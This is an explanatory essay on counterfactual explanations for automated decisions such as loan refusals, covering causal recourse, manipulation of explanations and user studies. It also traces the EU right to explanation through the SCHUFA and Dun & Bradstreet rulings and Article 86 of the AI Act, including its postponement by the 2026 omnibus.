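Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give an example in which following a counterfactual explanation takes more effort than necessary. A person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender requires her salary plus five times her savings to reach $225,000. If nothing else changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her savings, which is enough to qualify. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work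 in general only if the changed features have no effect on the others. They propose searching instead for the action that takes the least effort, using a causal model to predict how it affects other features.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They argued that people could still use counterfactuals to check their data for errors. This is correct, since fixing a wrongly recorded income does not change anyone's debts, but it does not justify using counterfactuals as advice about the future.

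The causal remedy assumes a complete and correct causal model, which a lender is unlikely to have. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) takes a probabilistic approach to that problem, and *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) still deals with uncertainty about which features affect which.

Lenders also retrain their models, so an applicant may do everything the explanation mentioned and find that the rule has changed. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the lender could promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a certain time. This promise would also protect her from side effects the lender failed to foresee, as long as it depends only on the change she was told to make.

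### Several answers, and dishonest ones

One decision usually has many counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people a varied set. DiCE, a method by Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan, produces such a set by favouring counterfactuals that differ from one another. The applicant could then see that either more income or less debt would change the decision, and choose which to pursue.

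Barocas and colleagues warn that enough counterfactual explanations would let an outsider reconstruct the model. In the loan example, two explanations already reveal a lot, because if raising income by 10 has the same effect as cutting debt by 5, debt must weigh twice as much as income. Firms that value secrecy will therefore limit the number of explanations and decide which ones people see.

A dishonest firm could go further and manipulate the explanations deliberately. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models whose counterfactuals appeared to require equally large changes from two groups when an auditor examined them. When the researchers slightly altered the data of people in the favoured group, the search found much smaller changes for them. The manipulation works on methods that improve an answer step by step, including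 DiCE and the original method, because a slightly different starting point can lead them to a different result. Slack and colleagues found that adding random noise at the start of the search, using fewer features or choosing a simpler model made the explanations more robust. An honest firm or a well-equipped auditor could take these precautions, but an applicant who sees only her own explanation cannot detect the manipulation.

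### Tests with users

For some years researchers invented counterfactual methods much faster than they tested them on people. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* and found that only 21% had been tested on users. Only seven had been compared with another method in such a test. Most of the existing studies found counterfactuals useful, though often only in comparison with no explanation. The preference for changing as few features as possible rested largely on intuition. In one series of experiments that Keane and colleagues describe, people rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one.

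Later user studies give developers little reason to trust the usual measures of quality. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, and compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the number and size of the changes. Across all the explanations, only one measure was significantly correlated with overall ratings, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). That measure is how much closer the imaginary case lies to its predicted class than to any other. Combining several measures did not reliably help. The study could detect only large effects within each dataset and used a single method to generate the explanations, but it should have detected a measure that closely matched human judgement.

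Presentation may also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that users benefit when counterfactuals give a range of values instead of a single one.

### Suspected discrimination and wrong data

The law-school experiment showed that a counterfactual can reveal discrimination. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model treated her differently because of it. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

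Later methods make evidence of discrimination harder to find. To give people advice they can use, developers often prevent the search for counterfactuals from changing race, sex or other fixed traits. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs a search that can change those traits. In Goodman and Flaxman's simulated lending example, such a search would have shown that race affected the outcome if it had covered the lender's final decision and not just the model's predictions.

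Even an unrestricted search can miss indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule, such as one based on postcodes, disadvantages one group. Courts and regulators look for this by comparing outcomes between groups. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe an American rule of thumb for hiring, under which a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' hiring rates signals a problem. If a company hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.4. This ratio can't be calculated from one person's explanation, and Wachter and colleagues agree that large-scale statistics are better for finding systematic bias.

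They are more optimistic that counterfactuals can help people correct wrong data. The GDPR lets people correct their records but, on their reading, does not oblige anyone to say which records mattered, so a person might have to check thousands of entries. A counterfactual tells her which records to check, but these can be the wrong ones. Suppose the loan applicant owes €4,000 and the bank has recorded €10,000 by mistake. Her true score is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.52, enough for approval. With the original MADs, the bank tells her only that she needed a higher income. She checks her income, finds it correct and gives up without checking the debt.

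### Whether it would satisfy the law

Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactuals "meet and exceed" the GDPR's information requirements. This is doubtful even on their own narrow reading, in which the law requires a general account of the system. The Article 29 Working Party suggested that such an account include the categories of data used and why they are relevant. A counterfactual about the applicant's income covers one category and doesn't explain why it is relevant. Wachter and colleagues concede that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to understand how a system works.

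On Selbst and Powles's broader reading, the information must help a person use her rights, so whether it is adequate depends on which right she wants to use. The specialists in the study by State and colleagues saw SHAP scores and contrastive explanations, which present similar cases with a different outcome. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR, but found that the specialists' view of compliance likewise depended on how far an explanation let people exercise their rights. Explaining what would change an outcome has still had some official support. The Working Party thought that insurers could usefully give drivers tips on lowering their premiums, and in 2025 the Court of Justice mentioned telling people how different data would have changed their result.

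## The right to explanation in court rulings and in Article 86 of the AI Act

Wachter and colleagues had cited older German rulings in which the credit bureau SCHUFA's scoring did not count as an automated decision. The Court of Justice ruled differently in December 2023, in Case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA reported a poor score, and SCHUFA would describe its method to the applicant only in outline. The Court held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it automatically calculates how likely a person is to pay and another company "draws strongly" on the result in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with that person.

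This ruling widened the reach of any duty to explain. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the bureau would not have had to explain its logic to the applicant. The bank might have had to, but banks generally do not know how a bureau calculates its scores. The ruling places the duty on the company that has the information. It also narrows the loophole of having an employee sign off on a computer's result. The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score, and the case did not test the limit, because a poor score from SCHUFA led to a refusal almost every time.

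In a non-binding opinion in a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) notes that the Court's earlier ruling also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody invokes it. Goodman and Flaxman had assumed much the same when they wrote that the article could prohibit many algorithms in common use.

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had already won similar arguments in the Netherlands. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud counted as automated because human involvement was little more than symbolic. It ordered the companies to tell drivers more about automated decisions, including how Uber matched them with passengers and how Ola calculated their fraud scores. These rulings did not bind courts in other countries,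 and the Court of Justice had yet to settle what "meaningful information" meant.

### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company argued in court that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more than it already had, but it lost in 2019.

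The credit-scoring company had told CK only her score and that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided the company had done enough, and CK sued again.

The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum was:

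- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in a certain age band counts the same.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have covered at least 25 comparable people, with their data not anonymised, so that she could check whether the company had told her the truth. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this.

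The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", on which Selbst and Powles had based much of their argument. The words used in the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR suggest that the information should be useful, the Romanian word that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish words that it should be important. The English and German words can refer to either its intelligibility or its value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the information's purpose and reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Citing Recital 71 in support, the Court concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

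Under the judgment, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula on its own does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used, however complex the system is. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

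The bank in the earlier loan example uses a formula that adds points for income and subtracts them for debt. It might tell the applicant that it used her income and debts, that a euro of debt counted twice as much as a euro of income, and that either €10,000 more income or €5,000 less debt would have been enough. That explanation would probably meet the Court's standard. A lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs would find it much harder to write an accurate explanation this short.

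The Court's suggestion about different data resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed, but the Court did not require them. The judgment also helps an applicant whose counterfactual leaves out the incorrect record, because she can learn which data the bank used. The opening words of Article 15 entitle her to the data themselves, so she can check each entry.

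Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information should be complete enough for the person to verify that the stated method really led to the result, and that it should normally include the criteria and their weights. The Court's answer included neither requirement, so it gave people less help in checking whether the company's account is true. The Court did find that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached CK's actual profile, including why that profile differed from the favourable result it had given her.

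### Trade secrets

An Austrian statute generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison cases the expert wanted.

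Companies can therefore no longer decide for themselves that secrecy outweighs the right to an explanation. But the applicant may never see the information, and has to trust the authority to understand and test it properly. Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be uncommon, because in his view the GDPR does not entitle people to technical details like the algorithm.

### The 2016 claim and the 2017 denial after the judgment

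Goodman and Flaxman were right that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, although their legal argument was incomplete. The Court found the right in Article 15, which they had overlooked, and interpreted that article using Recital 71, which they had dropped from their argument. It also said that the right of access in Article 15 forms a whole with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, which they had come to rely on. However, it did not hold that a company must explain an individual decision before making it.

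Goodman and Flaxman's technical standard, that a human must be able to understand the trained model, has less support in the judgment. The Court was concerned with whether the affected person can understand the explanation, which a company might achieve without making the whole model interpretable. But the Court also refused to accept complexity as an excuse, which supports their view that users of complex models would need ways to explain them.

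Wachter and colleagues had argued that a recital cannot create a right by itself, and the judgment does not contradict that. They were also right that companies need not disclose their full algorithm and that trade secrets can limit access. The right still applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, though the SCHUFA ruling widened that category. But the Court rejected their main conclusion, that Article 15 entitles people only to a general account of the system. Its main reason was that people need to understand a decision in order to contest it, a point that Wachter and colleagues had themselves considered in connection with Article 22.

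The judgment cites no academic work. In a footnote, Richard de la Tour lists Goodman and Flaxman's paper and the reply by Wachter and colleagues first among nine publications. He welcomes their "diversity of positions" but does not say which of the two papers he finds more convincing. He cites Selbst and Powles for the view that the information must be judged by what it enables a person to do, and other scholars for the right to an explanation itself. The footnote is evidence that the 2016 paper had become part of the standard legal literature, but not that it persuaded him or the judges.

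### What Article 86 requires

The GDPR's right may not cover decisions that a human makes with the help of AI, though many people face them. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a separate provision for such cases. Article 86 lets any person affected by certain decisions ask for an explanation, and it does not require that the system processed personal data about them. The explanation must come from the deployer, the organization that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank or an employer, and not from the company that developed it. A deployer that bought its software may know little about how it works. The Court of Justice avoided this problem in SCHUFA by placing the duty on the credit bureau.

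Article 86 applies only to decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, gives as examples systems that screen job applicants, grade students, assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance or decide on public benefits. Annex III also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them.

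Some systems used for these purposes are not classed as high-risk because they do not materially influence decisions. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 does not cover these systems. But they argue that a deployer of a high-risk system cannot avoid giving an explanation by claiming that it used the system only in a minor way. Otherwise, a deployer could defeat the right just by making that claim.

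Article 86 is less clear about how much the decision must depend on the AI. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" the AI's output, while the accompanying Recital 171 describes decisions based mainly on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner write that the legislators deliberately made Article 86 broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, but that the SCHUFA ruling then broadened Article 22 and removed much of the need for Article 86. They argue that Article 86 must still add something, and would apply it to any use of AI that by its nature can materially influence the outcome. The recital's word "mainly" points to a higher threshold than the one they propose.

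The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She does not have to prove the harm before asking for an explanation.

If she meets these conditions, the deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could expect to learn whether the software's low ranking ruled her out or a recruiter independently reached the same view, and what counted most against her. Article 86 puts the right to an explanation of an individual decision in a binding article, which the European Parliament had failed to do in the GDPR.

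Article 86 does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that *Dun & Bradstreet* should be the guide, because the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word "meaningful" and explanations under both should enable people to use their other rights. That is a good argument about purpose, but the GDPR requires information about the logic involved in the processing, whereas Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A deployer could therefore argue that Article 86 lets it say less about how the software works.

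Two further paragraphs of Article 86 limit the right. Paragraph 2 allows exceptions under EU or national law. Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. Article 86 therefore covers fewer cases as courts interpret the GDPR more generously.

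The table compares the two laws, leaving aside for now the date from which Article 86 takes effect.

| | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's software refuses a loan with no human involved | The applicant can have the procedure and principles applied to her data explained | Credit scoring is on the list, but the GDPR takes precedence to the extent that it gives the same right |
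| A recruiter rejects a candidate after relying on an AI ranking | Only if the ranking effectively settles the matter, so that the decision counts as automated | The candidate can ask the employer about the ranking's role and the main elements of the decision |
| A streaming service recommends a film | No explanation, since the effect on the viewer is not significant enough | No explanation, since film recommendation is not on the list |

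Article 86 adds most in the recruiter's case. The SCHUFA ruling might also help the candidate, but it concerned a score that one company passed to another, so courts would have to extend it to an employer that uses its own ranking software.

### Where Article 86 came from

Neither the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act nor the Council's December 2022 position contained a right to explanation. The European Parliament (2023) added one as Article 68c in its amendments of 14 June 2023. Wendehorst and Dorffner recall that one of the most disputed questions about the Act was whether it should remain a product safety law or also give individuals strong rights. They consider the resulting Article 86 the only right in the strict sense that the Act gives to affected people.

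Wendehorst and BEUC have each claimed some credit for Article 86. Wendehorst had drafted individual rights for the Act in a 2021 study for the same Austrian ministry, and she and Dorffner write that the article goes back to those drafts at least indirectly. BEUC writes that it successfully called for the right. On the day of the vote, its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, welcomed the new consumer rights in Parliament's text, according to Fortune's *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023). Both claims come from interested parties, but they are compatible.

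Neither account of the article's origin mentions Goodman and Flaxman. Their paper had helped make the phrase "right to explanation" familiar, and the title of Article 68c used nearly the same phrase. This is not enough to show that the paper influenced the article, because by 2023 lawyers, regulators and campaigners had all used the phrase for years.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Most of the AI Act's rules, including Article 86 and the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Weeks before that date, the EU changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus. The EU cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up the necessary authorities.

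*Article 113* of the EU AI Act, as amended by the omnibus, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the Act in general, and December 2027 for the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk.

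Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, but Article 6(2), which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, does not apply to them until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. A loan applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that the legislators had a reason to delay the technical requirements but none to delay telling people why they were refused.

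The rule for existing systems is a more serious obstacle for the applicant. Under the amended Article 111(2), when a high-risk system was on the market or in use before Chapter III's new starting date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, the rule exempts every bank and employer using an Annex III system in December 2026, and continues to exempt them after December 2027 if the design stays the same. Public authorities, however, must ensure that the systems they use comply by 2 August 2030. The rule makes an exception for the Act's outright bans but not for Article 86.

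A court might still read the exemption more narrowly. The omnibus's Recital 39 describes it as giving *providers* time, and discusses certification and product design, which have little to do with answering a rejected applicant. But the same recital extends the exemption to new copies of a system if a single unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market before the deadline. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights and human rights organisations, warns that the delay gives companies a reason to market systems before the deadline and so avoid the full high-risk duties.

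Even a deployer that wanted to give an explanation might lack the necessary information, because the postponed provisions include Article 13, which requires providers to give deployers instructions that help them interpret a system's output. For now, Article 86 is in force but probably helps few people, and the GDPR remains the main source of a right to explanation. The omnibus did not weaken that right, since it confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected apart from special rules on processing data for purposes such as correcting bias.

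In late 2024, a court in Sofia asked the Court of Justice about the AI Act, including Article 86, in a dispute over a phone company's automated billing (Case C-806/24). Another Bulgarian reference, Case C-245/25, followed in 2025. Both cases arose before Article 86's application date of August 2026, so the Court of Justice could deal with them without deciding what the article means.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, separately from the AI omnibus, to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions. A company could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify, but people would still need explanations to contest them. It had not passed by June 2026, when EDRi and its partners warned that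 the AI omnibus set a dangerous precedent for it.
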